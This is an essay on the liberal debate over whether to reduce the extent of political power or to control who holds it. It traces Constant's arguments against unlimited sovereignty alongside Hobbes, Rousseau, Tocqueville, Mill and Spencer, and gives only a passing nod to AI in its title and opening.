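# Limiting the extent of power or controlling who holds it: the liberal debate and its bearing on AI

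## What it means to limit power rather than change who holds it

Liberal political thought starts from the claim that individuals have rights which a government should not override. Liberals have never agreed on how to secure those rights. Some want to reduce political power itself by settling in advance what nobody in office may do. Others reply that a government needs ample power, and that the way to make it safe is to control the people who use it by choosing them well, watching them, setting them against one another, and limiting their time in office. After the French Revolution, the Lausanne-born writer and French politician Benjamin Constant (1767–1830) argued for limiting power itself. The same choice arises whenever a few people come to hold power, and it now applies to the control of very capable AI systems.

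One case shows what divides the two camps. Suppose an official in a provincial town may jail anyone he likes, without charge or trial, for as long as he likes. The townspeople could try five different reforms.

- They can reduce the extent of the power, which means how much its holder may or can do to others. A new law forbids anyone to keep a prisoner without trial. The official keeps his post and loses the power, and so does whoever comes after him.
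- They can select a better holder, the holder being the person, body or company in whose hands a power lies. The government dismisses the official and appoints somebody humane, or the townspeople elect somebody they trust.
- They can make the holder accountable, so that those whom the power affects are able to question, punish or remove him. A prisoner's family can now bring the official before a board of inquiry.
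- They can divide the power, placing parts of it in separate hands that can block one another. The official signs the warrant, and it has no force until a second official signs it too.
- They can shorten its duration. The official serves for one year and may not serve again.

In practice these measures overlap. An election chooses who holds power, and it also makes him accountable if he has to stand again. People easily mistake dividing power for reducing it. If two officials must sign a warrant instead of one, neither can jail anyone alone, but together they can jail exactly the people the single official could. Taking the power away from the official does not reduce it either if a minister in the capital now signs the warrants.

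One way to tell the remedies apart is to suppose that everyone who handles the warrants is malicious and that they all agree. They may still send an innocent baker to prison without a trial if the town has only chosen its official carefully, watched him, given him a partner, or limited him to a single year. Those reforms make the abuse less likely or shorter, but only reducing the extent of the power takes away their authority to do it. The test is one-sided, though. It ignores how often everyone would be malicious at once, and it leaves out that a town that gives up the power altogether will also lack it when its official knows of a real plot but cannot yet prove it.

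The remedies also depend on one another. An official with the power to jail anyone can jail the board of inquiry, and an official who is strong enough can prolong a short term. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes observed that assemblies in great danger let a dictator exercise all their power for a time, and that such dictators have taken power from assemblies more often than regents have taken it from infant kings.

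### Scope and capability

The extent of a power can mean its scope or its capability. Scope is the range of matters on which an authority is entitled to act, and lawyers can settle it by reading documents. Capability is what the holder is able to do, whether entitled to or not. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau gives an example of capability without scope in *The Social Contract* (1762). A brigand surprises him at the edge of a wood, and the brigand's pistol is a power, but it puts nobody under an obligation. In Hobbes's example of scope without capability, a king held prisoner by his enemies has not given away his right to rule, and his subjects must go on obeying the magistrates he appointed, although he cannot command anything himself.

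An official's legal scope can shrink while his means of enforcement grow, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose that parliament repeals a town official's power to jail without trial and lets him hold a suspect for at most two days before a judge must hear the case. In the same year, it gives him four times as many constables and a register of where everyone lives. His legal scope has narrowed, but if he decides to ignore the law, he can arrest everyone on a street by nightfall. Now suppose instead that a decree extends his power from one town to the entire province, and from thieves to anybody suspected of disloyalty, while the treasury stops paying his guards and they leave. The law would let him jail half the province, but without his guards he can jail hardly anyone.

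A proposal to "limit power" is incomplete until its author explains whether it would reduce the power's scope (what its holder is allowed to do) or its capability (what its holder is able to do). A limit on scope depends on people who respect it, such as a jailer who refuses to take a prisoner without papers. A limit on capability still works against a holder who ignores the law, but it tends to have greater drawbacks, since having fewer constables to clear the street also means having fewer to catch burglars.

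Older texts do not always distinguish the scope of a government's power from the amount of force it has. In *Principles of Politics Applicable to All Governments* (2003), the first complete English version of a manuscript of 1806, Constant uses "power", "authority", "government" and sometimes even "force" more or less as synonyms. His translator, Dennis O'Keeffe, warns readers of this and adds that the contrast between power and authority became important in political writing only with the sociologist Max Weber. Constant's rules are mostly about scope. In *On the Sovereignty of the People* (1815), he insists that there are subjects on which no legislature has the right to pass a law. But in the same essay he blames oppression on a "degree of force", which could equally describe the number of constables.

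### Two doctrines of unlimited sovereignty

Somebody gave the town official his power and can take it back, and the chain of such grants leads up to the sovereign. Sovereignty is the highest political authority in a society, from which other public powers derive. Hobbes and Rousseau both concluded, for nearly opposite reasons, that nothing limits this authority, or at least nothing that a subject could invoke against it.

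Hobbes argues that people without a common power over them live in a war of every man against his neighbour. To escape it, each agrees with every other to authorise all the acts of one man or one assembly. This sovereign is not a party to the agreement, so he cannot break it. If a subject claims that the sovereign has broken some promise, no judge stands above them both, so only force can settle the dispute. And because every subject has authorised whatever the sovereign does, no subject can complain that the sovereign has wronged him. Hobbes applies this even to King David, who had the innocent Uriah killed. He says David sinned against God but did not wrong Uriah, because Uriah had himself given David the right to do as he pleased.

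For Hobbes, a prisoner whom the sovereign jails without trial can no more claim injustice than Uriah could against David. The prisoner still has a few liberties. He need not confess, and he may fight off those who attack him, because no agreement can sign away the defence of one's own body. He may also sue if the sovereign relies on an existing law, but not if the sovereign simply uses his power.

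Hobbes thought the sovereign's power was the same whoever held it. The republic of Lucca had the word LIBERTAS written in great letters on its towers, but he denied that a man there had any more immunity from the service of the commonwealth than a man in Constantinople under the sultan. He wrote that people who live under a king blame monarchy for what they suffer, and people who live under an assembly blame democracy. Constant agreed that they blame the wrong thing, but thought they should blame the size of the power. Hobbes did prefer monarchy, because a king grows rich and secure only if his subjects do, whereas a corrupt member of an assembly may gain more from treachery or civil war. But he presented this as a matter of convenience, since he thought monarchies and democracies differ in how well they keep the peace and that subjects of either owe the same obedience.

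Hobbes held that kings who rule under limits, or for a fixed term, are not sovereigns but ministers of whoever can limit or replace them. The kings of Sparta, for example, were ministers of the ephors, the magistrates who he thought held sovereignty there. His theory therefore allows all five reforms of the town official, as things a sovereign does to its servants. None of them reduces the sovereign's own power, and he argued that reducing it would require a greater power.

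Hobbes argues that unlimited power may have evil consequences, but that the lack of it leads to perpetual war, which is worse. He had lived through the English Civil War and blamed it on the opinion that king, Lords and Commons shared the sovereignty. He offers little other evidence. He admits that critics will ask where subjects have ever acknowledged such a power, and he answers by asking where a kingdom has ever been long free of sedition. He then rejects all arguments from practice, on the ground that even if men everywhere built their houses on sand, it wouldn't follow that they should. This means he can't cite practice for his own side either. Although he sets no limit on the scope of the sovereign's power, he holds that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

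Rousseau thinks it absurd to submit to a master in exchange for tranquillity, since there is tranquillity in dungeons too. Yet the surrender he asks for is no smaller. Each person gives himself, with all his rights, to the whole community, and Rousseau thinks this is safe because of who receives them. Everyone gives up the same, so nobody has an interest in making the terms harsh. Everyone also gains the same right over each of the others that he yields to them, so in giving himself to all he gives himself to nobody. The surrender must be total because, if individuals kept some rights, no common superior could settle disputes between them and the public. Each would judge his own case, and they would slide back into the state of nature. Hobbes also argued from the need for a common judge, though Rousseau otherwise has little sympathy for him.

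The resulting holder of power, which Rousseau calls the Sovereign, is the body of citizens acting together to make law. Because it consists only of its members, he argues, it can have no interest contrary to theirs. It need give them no guarantee, because "it is impossible for the body to wish to hurt all its members". No fundamental law can bind it, not even the social contract. This may be the purest case of relying on the holder, since giving unlimited authority to the people who will live under it is supposed to remove the danger.

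A body that cannot wish to hurt all its members might still be willing to hurt one. Rousseau answers this worry in the second book of *The Social Contract* by limiting the form a sovereign act can take. The general will, his name for the common will of the citizens directed at their common interest, must come from all the citizens and apply to all of them, so it can lay down general rules but cannot pronounce on a named man or a particular fact. When the people of Athens voted honours to one person and penalties to another, he argues, they were acting as a magistrate and no longer as Sovereign. Hobbes had also used the example of Athens, where the citizens could vote to banish a man for ten years without accusing him of anything, and he held that the sovereign people had every right to do it.

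On Rousseau's principles, the assembled citizens could never order the arrest of the baker, but the requirement of generality does not obviously stop them from passing a law that lets officials detain anybody who belongs to a class of suspicious persons. Rousseau allows the law to set up classes of citizens and state the qualifications for belonging to them, provided that it names nobody. He also says the Sovereign can give others the right to punish criminals, though it cannot exercise that right itself. He adds that the Sovereign cannot impose burdens useless to the community, but he makes the Sovereign the sole judge of what the community needs. His real protection is that each citizen, when voting, thinks of himself as one of those whom the law will bind. This works well for a tax that everyone pays, but much less well for a detention law if most voters feel certain that they will never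 be among the suspects. Constant made a different objection, that a few people must always act in the name of all.

Within about a dozen years, France saw unlimited power claimed first in the name of the people and then for a single ruler. Those who wanted Louis XVI put to death argued that the people's will made the law and that insurrection was that will in action. During the Terror of 1793–94, a small Committee of Public Safety governed in the people's name, and Constant recalled laws based on mere suspicion, judgments without due process and innumerable imprisonments. In July 1795 Emmanuel Sieyès, himself a revolutionary, told the Convention that unlimited powers were "a political monster", and that the French had given the sovereignty of the people the pomp and absolute claims of their former kings. By 1804 France had an emperor, Napoleon, and the latest of some half-dozen constitutions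 since 1791. Soon afterwards Louis-Matthieu Molé published essays defending the absolute authority of a single ruler, who he said was "no longer a man but a people" and so could not be called arbitrary. Constant wrote his manuscript in 1806, under Napoleon, having watched the same claim to unlimited authority pass from the committee to the emperor.

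## Constant's argument that the extent of power is the danger

Sieyès had reached the same conclusion as Constant eleven years earlier. In a speech of July 1795, he argued that people who form a political association pool as few of their rights as possible, and only what each of them needs to be secure in his rights and duties, whereas Rousseau's contract requires them to pool everything. Constant copied the passage into the notes to his manuscript and named Condorcet, Beccaria and Paine as others who had protested against boundless authority. He did not present the idea as new, but he claimed that nobody had yet drawn out all its consequences.

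He drew them out in two works with almost the same title, a manuscript of 1806 and the *Principles of Politics* he published in May 1815. The first chapter of the 1815 book, the essay *On the Sovereignty of the People*, reuses whole passages of the manuscript. *Constant's Political Thought* (Capaldi, 2003) contrasts the short book, which concentrates on constitutional monarchy, with the long manuscript, which deliberately leaves aside the choice between forms of government because Constant wanted principles that would hold in both a monarchy and a republic. Both works contain his best-known image. People who suffer under an excessive power blame whoever holds it, and Constant tells them, in Casey Bowman's 1996 translation of the 1815 text, that "It is the weapon and not the arm you must deal with severely," adding that some maces are too heavy for human hands.

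### Where authority comes from and how far it goes

Constant finds two claims in Rousseau and accepts one, that all legitimate authority comes from the general will. He reasons that a law expresses either the will of everybody or the will of a few, and that something must have given the few this privilege. Force cannot have done so, because force belongs to whoever seizes it, and everyone may then try to seize it in turn. If instead everyone else agrees to be ruled by the few, their power rests on the general will. A king or even a priesthood can therefore rule legitimately, as long as people accept its rule in their minds.

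Constant rejects the claim that whatever the general will orders is legitimate. He argues that authority needs a proper purpose as well as a proper source, so a nation united against one man has no more right than a despot to oppress him. The sovereignty of the people means that no general or faction may take power without a mandate, but it does not settle how much power a mandate can give. On Constant's view, the townspeople may elect an official but cannot give him the power to jail the baker without a trial, because a people cannot delegate authority it never had.

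### Four arguments for blaming the power

Rousseau thought citizens could safely surrender all their rights because the people who receive the power also live under it, so that in giving himself to everybody, each citizen gives himself to nobody. Constant replies that this stops being true as soon as the sovereign has to do anything. The citizens as a body cannot arrest a thief or collect a tax, so they appoint people to act for them. Those people are no longer in the same position as everyone else, because they profit from what the others have given up and may profit more if the terms of the surrender become harsher. Each citizen has therefore given himself to the few who act in everybody's name.

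Rousseau tried to separate the rights of society from the rights of its government, but Constant thinks this makes matters worse. Suppose a nation accepts that society may expel a minority that has deeply offended it, though the government may not. A government that wants to persecute a group first makes people fear that group and then appeals to the nation. A few frightened, fanatical or paid men speak as if they were the nation and silence everyone else. The government then expels the group and claims that it is only obeying the nation. Constant concludes that we should grant society only those rights that a government could exercise without danger. He makes one exception, the right to change the form of government. He thinks no people should delegate that right, but he also doubts that a people can exercise it directly, and he thinks it dangerous to proclaim.

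Constant is less careful about what Rousseau wrote. He accuses Rousseau of using "government" so broadly that it includes even the voters, but his editor, Etienne Hofmann, could not identify the passage and points out that in *The Social Contract* the word means the body that carries out the laws. Rousseau also denied that anyone could represent the people in making law. Constant replies that this would mean nobody can exercise sovereignty at all, which is a fair point about a country the size of France. Even in a small city where the citizens vote on every law in person, some people still have to enforce the laws, for instance by running the jail. Still, the argument removes only one reason for trusting officials, the belief that rulers and ruled are the same people. Someone who trusts officials for another reason, such as the voters' ability to dismiss them, could accept the whole argument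 and still see no need to reduce their power.

Constant also tries to explain why sincere friends of liberty had defended unlimited power. They had learned their politics from history, where they read of one man or a small group doing great harm with immense power. They grew angry with the men, took the power from them and gave it to society. It then passed to the majority, and from there to a few hands, and did as much harm as before. Constant finds an ancient parallel in the philosopher Condillac's account of Carthage, where each new body created to restrain another needed restraining itself. The Carthaginians created the Suffetes to restrain the aristocrats of the Senate, the Tribunal of the Hundred to restrain the Suffetes, and the Tribunal of the Five to control the Hundred.

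Constant argues by comparing cases. People who look only at who holds power have to blame monarchy in one country, democracy in another and representative government in a third. Constant finds it more plausible to blame what these governments had in common, which was unlimited power. To test this, he would need a state that kept the same sort of rulers but reduced the extent of their power, and he describes none. His story about Carthage, taken from a course of study written for a young prince, is not such a case. It concerns people who kept adding supervisors, which is a different mistake from transferring unlimited power to a new holder.

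Constant comes closest to a proper comparison when he remarks that modern governments are less unbridled than the tyrants of the ancient republics, partly because nobody any longer believes that even a whole society may kill without trial. He wrote this about twelve years after the Terror, when by his own account there were a hundred judicial murders a day. He also admits that excessive power does not always do the same harm, because circumstances and people's dispositions may soften it. If dispositions can soften it, it matters to some extent who holds the power.

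Constant holds that the power itself does the harm, and he explains why parties seldom try to get rid of it. A party out of office expects to inherit the power its enemies hold, so it attacks the present ministers, or the class they come from, and leaves their powers alone. Once it can put its own people in office, it never thinks those powers reach far enough. Constant applies this even to men whose intentions are pure. His example is the Constituent Assembly of 1789, which began by recognising rights that did not depend on society and was soon intruding into the most private parts of people's lives. The governments that replaced it went further.

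Constant identifies a party's bias toward preserving powers it hopes to use, but a biased party may still be right. A party might spare the power to jail suspects for this reason, and the country might still need that power. A party that expects to lose office soon has good reason to do the opposite and shrink the power its rivals will inherit, and Constant observes that everyone takes a turn in the minority. His point therefore holds best for parties that are confident of winning.

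Constant answers Hobbes by rejecting the claim that the sovereign's power must be absolute. In Constant's summary, Hobbes argues that society needs a power to punish because people do not keep their agreements unless compelled, a common force because it may be attacked, and laws because people make conflicting claims. From each need Hobbes concludes that the sovereign's power must be absolute. Constant accepts the needs but says they justify only limited power. The sovereign may punish only the guilty, make war only if the society is attacked, and make only laws that are necessary and just. If power is limited in this way, democracy, aristocracy and monarchy are three ways of assigning the same limited authority.

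Constant is right that needing a power does not mean needing it to be absolute. A town can need constables without needing to let them search any house they like. But Hobbes had a reason for calling sovereignty absolute, since he held that whoever could judge the sovereign would be the real sovereign. All of Constant's limits raise that difficulty, because somebody must decide who is guilty and which laws are necessary. Constant answered that public opinion would enforce the limits first, and a balance of powers after it.

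### Whether good holders would be enough

Constant insists that excessive power is an evil in anybody's hands. Yet shortly before this in the manuscript, he urges caution because sovereignty, though an abstraction, is exercised by real people. He says we should take the precautions we would take with a very powerful weapon that might fall into unreliable hands. This argument rests on doubts about the people who hold power, as do his arguments about delegation and party ambition. It is therefore not obvious what would remain of his case if a country could guarantee that its rulers were good.

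A guarantee that covered only the present ruler would do little to weaken Constant's argument, since the power would outlast the ruler. A hereditary throne passes to whoever is born next, and that heir grows up among flatterers. Election works better, but only if the office is narrow. Constant accepts Montesquieu's observation that the people choose well when they fill particular posts, because they know which general has won battles and which judge leaves litigants satisfied. Voters have no such facts to go on when they fill an office that directs opinion, industry and morals in general. So the wider an office becomes, the harder it is for even honest and attentive voters to fill it well. Constant also points out that his opponents contradict themselves when they treat the people as infallible on the day they choose their rulers and as unfit to manage their own affairs the day after.

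Even if every future ruler were guaranteed to mean well, they could still make mistakes. In the third book of the manuscript, Constant discusses writers who wanted to entrust more to government, among them the statesman and financier Jacques Necker, who called the sovereign the tutor of public happiness. Constant says these writers must assume that rulers know better than the ruled, that rulers' mistakes do less harm, and that the harm done by their methods does not outweigh the good they aim at. He doubts all three assumptions. He argues that the rulers of a civilised country are only a small part of its educated class, and that there is no reason to think them wiser than the rest. A man in office also has less time to reflect than an equally enlightened man outside it, and more reason to persist in an error.

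Constant also argues that a government's mistakes are more harmful and harder to correct than an individual's. A merchant who misjudges his interest loses money, notices, and changes course without asking anyone. When a government misjudges, the law makes everyone share in the error. The government is further from the effects, notices them later, and fears that a reversal will discredit it. By then people have arranged their affairs around the mistake, so correcting it hurts them again. Constant also holds that a government never persuades when it acts as a government, since it may begin with advice but ends with threats.

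Constant's comparison understates the harm that private mistakes can do. He writes that as long as the government stays neutral, a mistake harms only the person who makes it, but a builder's mistake can bring a house down on its tenants. Elsewhere he allows for such cases by letting the state step in where people's interests collide. His argument still has force because even well-meant mistakes spread further when the person who makes them controls more.

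Rulers who were infallible as well as kind would escape this argument, but Constant would still have one about security. He says that when authority has no limit, people have lost their security in law, and any security they still have in fact is an accident. A baker is at an official's mercy even if the official is gentle and has never jailed him. If somebody could guarantee the official's gentleness, the baker's safety would no longer be an accident, and this argument would lose much of its weight. Constant would then have to rely on his claim that part of each person's life is by right outside anyone's jurisdiction, which concerns what people are owed and has little to do with danger. On that view, a ruler who dictates the baker's religion wrongs him even if that religion is the true one.

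Constant's arguments therefore support a weaker claim than his image of the weapon, which suggests that a great power is dangerous whoever holds it. They give good reason to think that nobody can know in advance who will hold such a power, and that its extent determines how much harm the worst holder can do.

### The constitution that Constant wanted

Constant gives government two necessary tasks, punishing offences and resisting foreign attack, and lets it tax people to pay for them. He thinks a nation could live securely under a government that did nothing else. He does not want government to be weak in those tasks, and Capaldi describes his preference as limited but strong government.

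Constant limits these tasks by rights that no authority may violate. In 1815, he lists individual liberty, religious liberty, the liberty to hold an opinion and make it public, the enjoyment of property, and a guarantee against everything arbitrary. He is more specific in the manuscript. People may do whatever does not hurt others. They may publish what they think, provided that it harms no one and provokes no wrongful act. Nobody may arrest, detain or judge them except according to law and with due process, which is the protection that the townspeople lack against their official.

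Constant explains the limits of public authority by comparing the state to a group of men who pool part of their wealth in a business. The majority may decide how to use the common fund, but no court would let it vote away what each partner has kept for himself. Some matters, such as religion, concern everybody but are not part of the common fund. Government may intervene in them only where people's interests clash, to prevent friction.

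Constant accepted most of the practical conclusions of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, but refused to follow him in basing these rights on usefulness. Almost any order can be useful. Forbidding people to leave their houses would end highway robbery, and Constant says that this sort of reasoning had turned France into one vast prison. If the government judges what is useful, usefulness cannot limit the government. His own foundation for the rights is not very firm either, because he asserts them more than he derives them. Timmermans (2021), in *Benjamin Constant and the limits of popular sovereignty*, notes that somebody has to define and justify the boundary of society's competence, and that scholars have rarely addressed this problem. A government and a pamphleteer, for example, are likely to dispute whether a pamphlet "harms" anyone.

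Constant decides how much authority there should be before he distributes it, because separate powers that are unlimited in total can combine. *Benjamin Constant and Constitutionalism* (Vincent, 2015) describes his five powers, which are the ministers, a hereditary chamber, an elected chamber, the courts, and what he called the neutral power. Montesquieu and the American founders had distinguished only three. Whoever holds the neutral power leaves governing to the ministers, but can dismiss them or dissolve the elected chamber if either becomes too dominant. In an earlier manuscript Constant gave this role to a council of officials elected for life. From 1814, when France had a king again, he gave it to the hereditary monarch. He thought the French constitution of 1795 had failed partly because it provided neither a veto over the legislature nor any way to dissolve it.

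The ministers have to answer for what they do. Vincent explains that a minister who breaks the law can be prosecuted like any other citizen, while one who merely makes bad decisions within his office can lose the office but should not face a criminal court. Constant also wanted voters to elect their deputies directly, because he expected deputies distant from their voters to pursue their own interests. Sieyès disagreed, favouring indirect election and arguing that deputies should rise above the interests of their districts. A free press would keep watch on all of them. The Revolution had destroyed the institutions that once stood between the individual and the state, and according to Capaldi, Constant looked above all to the press to replace them and to draw attention to ministers' abuses.

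Most of this machinery controls the people in power, so Constant cared about the remedies that the other camp prefers, but he denied that they could work on unlimited power. The neutral power even relies partly on its holder's character, because it requires a monarch who can dismiss any minister and is content not to govern in the minister's place.

Constant's conduct in 1815 shows how far he would cooperate with a ruler he distrusted. On 19 March, the day before Napoleon returned to the Tuileries from exile on Elba, Constant published an article comparing him to Attila and Genghis Khan. Less than four weeks later he met the emperor and agreed to draft amendments to the constitution for him. Many people, then and since, have called this opportunism. Vincent finds it consistent with Constant's career-long principle that liberty is possible under any form of government that includes certain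 guarantees. His theory also supports the decision, since he was accepting a bad ruler in return for reducing the ruler's power. The bargain was weak because Napoleon supervised the drafting of his own limits. His defeat at Waterloo ended the arrangement before anyone could learn whether he would have kept to them.

The remaining safeguard is that the people who carry out orders can refuse. Constant does not ask citizens to resist every law that infringes their rights. If a bad law only requires a sacrifice from them, they may put up with it for the sake of public peace. But they have no duty to obey a law that commands them to abandon their friends or persecute defeated enemies. For Constant, anyone who believes a law is unjust also has an absolute duty not to help carry it out. During the Terror, some officials had excused staying in their posts by saying that crueller men would replace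 them if they resigned. Constant replies that, by this reasoning, a man could become the executioner of the innocent on the pretext that he would strangle them more gently.

Constant's list of rights restricts only the scope of a ruler's power, but this duty also reduces the ruler's capability, because subordinates refuse to carry out his orders. If every jailer in the province refused to take the baker, the official could not hold him even by ignoring the law. Constant calls this refusal a force of inertia and says that it brings no disorder. That seems optimistic, because his rule applies to any law that *appears* unjust, and a jailer who is allowed to refuse to enforce a wicked law may also refuse to enforce a good one that he dislikes.

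### The dispute over popular sovereignty

Scholars agree that Constant wanted to limit political authority, but they disagree about whether he believed in the sovereignty of the people at all. Timmermans writes that Cold War interpreters such as Isaiah Berlin overstressed his distrust of politics and reduced him to a defender of the private sphere. Influential studies by Stephen Holmes and Marcel Gauchet from 1980 onwards, and later work by Biancamaria Fontana and Helena Rosenblatt, presented him as an early theorist of liberal democracy who combined popular sovereignty with individual rights. Gauchet's reading resembles that of Bryan Garsten, who thinks Constant valued representative government because it lets people keep contesting any claim to speak for them. Holmes and Fontana treat Constant's defence of hereditary monarchy as a superficial concession to the politics of the day.

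*Popular Sovereignty that I Deny* (Ghins, 2020) rejects this picture. It argues that Constant regarded popular sovereignty as a dangerous fiction and put public opinion in its place as the basis of legitimate government. Factions had used the fiction to overturn constitutions, and Napoleon had used it to claim absolute power, backed by four plebiscites between 1800 and 1804. Ghins counts only five mentions of popular sovereignty in the 1806 manuscript, all unfavourable. His title comes from an 1830 article in which Constant wrote of "the system of popular sovereignty that I deny" and proposed to ban the word sovereignty. The disagreement arises partly because, as Ghins complains in *Public Opinion in Benjamin Constant's Political Thought*, scholars read later ideas of liberalism back into Constant, sometimes to defend their own. Ghins's *The People's Two Powers* dates the term "liberal democracy"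 to 1860s France, some thirty years after Constant's death.

Timmermans replies that Constant always thought of sovereignty as popular and limited, and that only his wording changed. In the 1830 article, Constant goes on to say that unlimited sovereignty exists nowhere, which suggests that he was denying only the unlimited kind. Timmermans takes popular sovereignty in Constant to mean that power is legitimate only with the assent of all. On her reading, it gives people a standard for criticising their government but does not make them the constitution's authors.

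The manuscript supports her on the narrow point, because Constant writes there, in his own voice, that the body of all citizens is sovereign and that authority from any other source is illegitimate. Ghins answers that Constant was reusing familiar phrases from the constitution of 1795 to argue for limits, which may explain some of the wording. It explains less well why Constant opened his 1815 book by praising the constitution for recognising the sovereignty of the people when, as Timmermans points out, the text he had drafted for Napoleon never mentions it. The dispute makes little difference to his argument about the extent of power. Whether he based legitimacy on the people's sovereignty or on public opinion, he held that a government needs the assent of the governed, and that even unanimous assent could not entitle it to punish an innocent man.

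## Why democracy did not remove the need for limits

A reader could accept everything Constant wrote about the Committee of Public Safety and Napoleon and still think that elections had solved the problem, since French voters had no peaceful way to remove either of them. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill describes this belief in *On Liberty* (1859). In his account, people once saw their rulers as natural enemies and tried to limit their power. Later they demanded rulers they could choose and dismiss, and some concluded that limits had only been needed against rulers whose interests opposed the people's, and that a nation did not have to be protected from its own will.

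Mill thinks the idea that the people need not limit their power over themselves seemed obvious only while popular government was something they dreamed or read about. Once a democratic republic covered a large part of the earth, they could see how one worked. They saw that self-government means the government "of each by all the rest", not of each person by himself. In practice, the popular will is the will of the largest or most active part of the people, who may want to oppress the others.

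Mill's point goes further than Constant's reply to Rousseau, which was that a few officials always act in the name of all. A democrat can answer Constant by making the officials easier to dismiss, but Mill's point holds even if they obey the voters perfectly. If most of the townspeople want the baker in jail, an official who must answer to them is more likely to put him there.

### The majority as a ruler

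The French magistrate Alexis de Tocqueville had made a similar case in *Democracy in America* (1835–40), after touring the United States. He compares a majority to a person whose opinions, and usually interests, conflict with those of another person, the minority. He argues that everyone admits a man with absolute power may use it to wrong his adversaries, and that men do not change their characters by joining together. "Unlimited power is in itself a bad and dangerous thing," he writes, and he would not give any number of people an authority he would refuse to each of them.

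Tocqueville imagines an American whom the majority has wronged and looks for someone who could help him. Public opinion is the majority's opinion. The legislature obeys the majority, the executive is its tool, the soldiers are the majority under arms, and the jury is the majority hearing cases. In some states the majority also elects the judges. Constant could rely on a hereditary king and chamber to check an elected majority. The Americans had neither, and Tocqueville did not believe anyone could found a new aristocracy. His description of the majority's power fits the states better than the federal government, whose judges serve for life.

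Tocqueville admits that tyrannical abuses were not frequent in America, but he says that no sure barrier prevented them and that the country's manners did more than its laws to keep government mild. Those manners were enough only for people whom Americans treated as citizens. About two million slaves lived in the country in 1830, and elected legislatures made the laws that kept them enslaved.

An all-powerful majority can also do harm because its attention wanders. Tocqueville describes a popular campaign to reform criminals. While the states eagerly built new penitentiaries, the public forgot the old prisons, which still held many of the inmates and grew filthier and more corrupt.

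His remedy is less radical than his language. He thinks one power must always predominate in a society, but he wants obstacles to slow it down: a legislature that represents the majority without always following its passions, an executive with some independence, and judges who are independent of both. These measures divide power and slow its use more than they reduce it.

Tocqueville also argues that a majority can silence people without using the law. An American author who offends the majority keeps his life and property, but his political career is over and his friends desert him. Mill agrees in *On Liberty*, saying that such social tyranny leaves fewer means of escape than many kinds of political oppression. A public that wants to persecute someone will also push the government past its limits, which is a problem for Constant, who expected public opinion to be the first thing that would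 hold a government to them.

### A gentle power that people elect

In his second volume, Tocqueville warns of a government that manages everyone's lives with little cruelty. The Roman emperors' power was unchecked and almost unlimited in scope, but they lacked the capability to control most of private life, so their tyranny fell hard on a few people and missed the rest. He thought a modern government could reach everyone, because its administration was better and its subjects were more alike.

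Tocqueville imagines a government that provides for people's security, foresees their needs, manages their main concerns and directs their industry. It seldom forces anyone to act, but it constantly restrains people through a network of small, complicated rules. It resembles a parent who wants his children never to grow up. The people elect this government and console themselves by thinking that they chose their own guardians. That does not satisfy Tocqueville, because he cares less about whom he must obey than about "the fact of extorted obedience".

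Constant's image of a weapon suggests a power that wounds people, whereas Tocqueville fears one that makes them dependent. He considers control over small matters especially dangerous because everybody feels it every day but it never provokes them to resist, so they slowly stop using their own will. Once they have lost the habit of managing their own affairs, he argues, they will not choose good rulers, which is the one task left to them. Constant had said that voters lack the facts to choose well for an office with very broad powers, and Tocqueville adds that living under such an office makes them worse judges.

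He still calls an elected guardian "infinitely preferable" to an irresponsible one, so it matters to him who holds power. He also thinks a democratic government should be active and powerful, and he tries to prevent its abuses with settled limits, private rights, strong courts, a free press, elected local bodies, and associations too large for a government to crush quietly.

Tocqueville expected a state that was republican at the top and monarchical everywhere else to collapse quickly, but this has not happened. Many elected governments have since taken over pensions, schools and medical care, and their voters still vote parties out of office. He was right, though, that a vote every few years gives a citizen very little say over the rules he meets every day.

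### Mill's two limits

Tocqueville asked for "distinct and settled limits" but did not say exactly where to set them. Mill complained that people decided such questions by personal preference, some wanting the government to cure every evil and others preferring to put up with almost any evil rather than extend its control. He proposed that society may use force or the pressure of opinion against an adult only "to prevent harm to others". He thought a person's own good was a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him.

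Mill's rule does not list protected activities, as Constant's rights do, but requires a particular kind of reason from anyone who interferes, so it covers matters that nobody thought to list, such as what a man drinks at home. Mill also bases his rule on utility rather than abstract rights. Constant had rejected utility as a foundation because a government can call almost anything useful. Mill answers by grounding utility in the permanent interests of mankind as a progressive being, and by ruling out in advance any compulsion of a person for his own benefit.

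Mill makes two exceptions, one for children and one for what he calls backward societies, where he thinks despotism is legitimate if it aims at the people's improvement and achieves it. He worked for most of his adult life for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. His second exception lets a ruler decide that the people he rules are not ready for liberty, which is just the sort of judgement that a limit on power should prevent a ruler from making.

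The word "harm" can also be interpreted broadly. Mill acknowledges this in his discussion of crime prevention in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, where he says that almost any freedom can be represented, "and fairly too", as making some offence easier to commit. An official who wants to jail the baker as a precaution would make this argument. Mill's rule does not allow him to jail the baker for the baker's own good, but it does not by itself require him to prove that the baker is dangerous. That requirement comes from the guarantee of due process on Constant's list.

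In the same chapter Mill argues separately that adding unnecessarily to the government's power is a "great evil", even when nobody is coerced. If the roads, railways, banks, insurance offices, universities and charities all became branches of the state, and their employees looked to the government for every promotion, he says that a free press and an elected legislature could not make the country free except in name. The ablest people would all be working for the government or hoping to, and those outside would lack the experience to criticise it. A more efficient administration would make matters worse. His example is Russia, where the Czar could send any official to Siberia but could not govern against the officials as a body, so replacing the Czar would have changed little.

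The harm principle limits the scope of government, while this second argument concerns its capability, including how many people depend on it for their living. Mill gives no measure of how much is too much, and his word "unnecessarily" leaves that to be argued case by case.

### From kings to parliaments

By the 1880s, Britain's Liberal Party was passing laws that worried the philosopher Herbert Spencer. His *The Man versus the State* (1884) lists dozens, from a ban on selling beer on Sundays in Wales to the inspection of white-lead works. He expects a Liberal to object that the old restraints came from an unaccountable power, whereas Parliament answers to the people. Spencer replies that a trade unionist whose union orders him to strike is still coerced, even though he had an equal vote in it. He adds that a people that elects a despot does not remain free just because it chose him. He concludes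 that liberals, who once limited the powers of kings, should now work on "putting a limit to the powers of Parliaments".

Spencer also tries to show where a majority's authority comes from. If most members of a book club decide that rifle practice matters more than reading, they may not spend the club's money on powder and targets, because nobody joined for that. Constant had similarly compared the state to a business partnership. Both comparisons are weak because a nation has no founding agreement that states its purposes. Spencer admits this, and adds that such an agreement could not bind later generations anyway. He asks instead what citizens would agree to now, almost unanimously, if they were starting afresh. He thinks they would accept majority decisions about defence, protection from crime and the use of land, but would refuse to let a majority choose their religion, clothes or drink.

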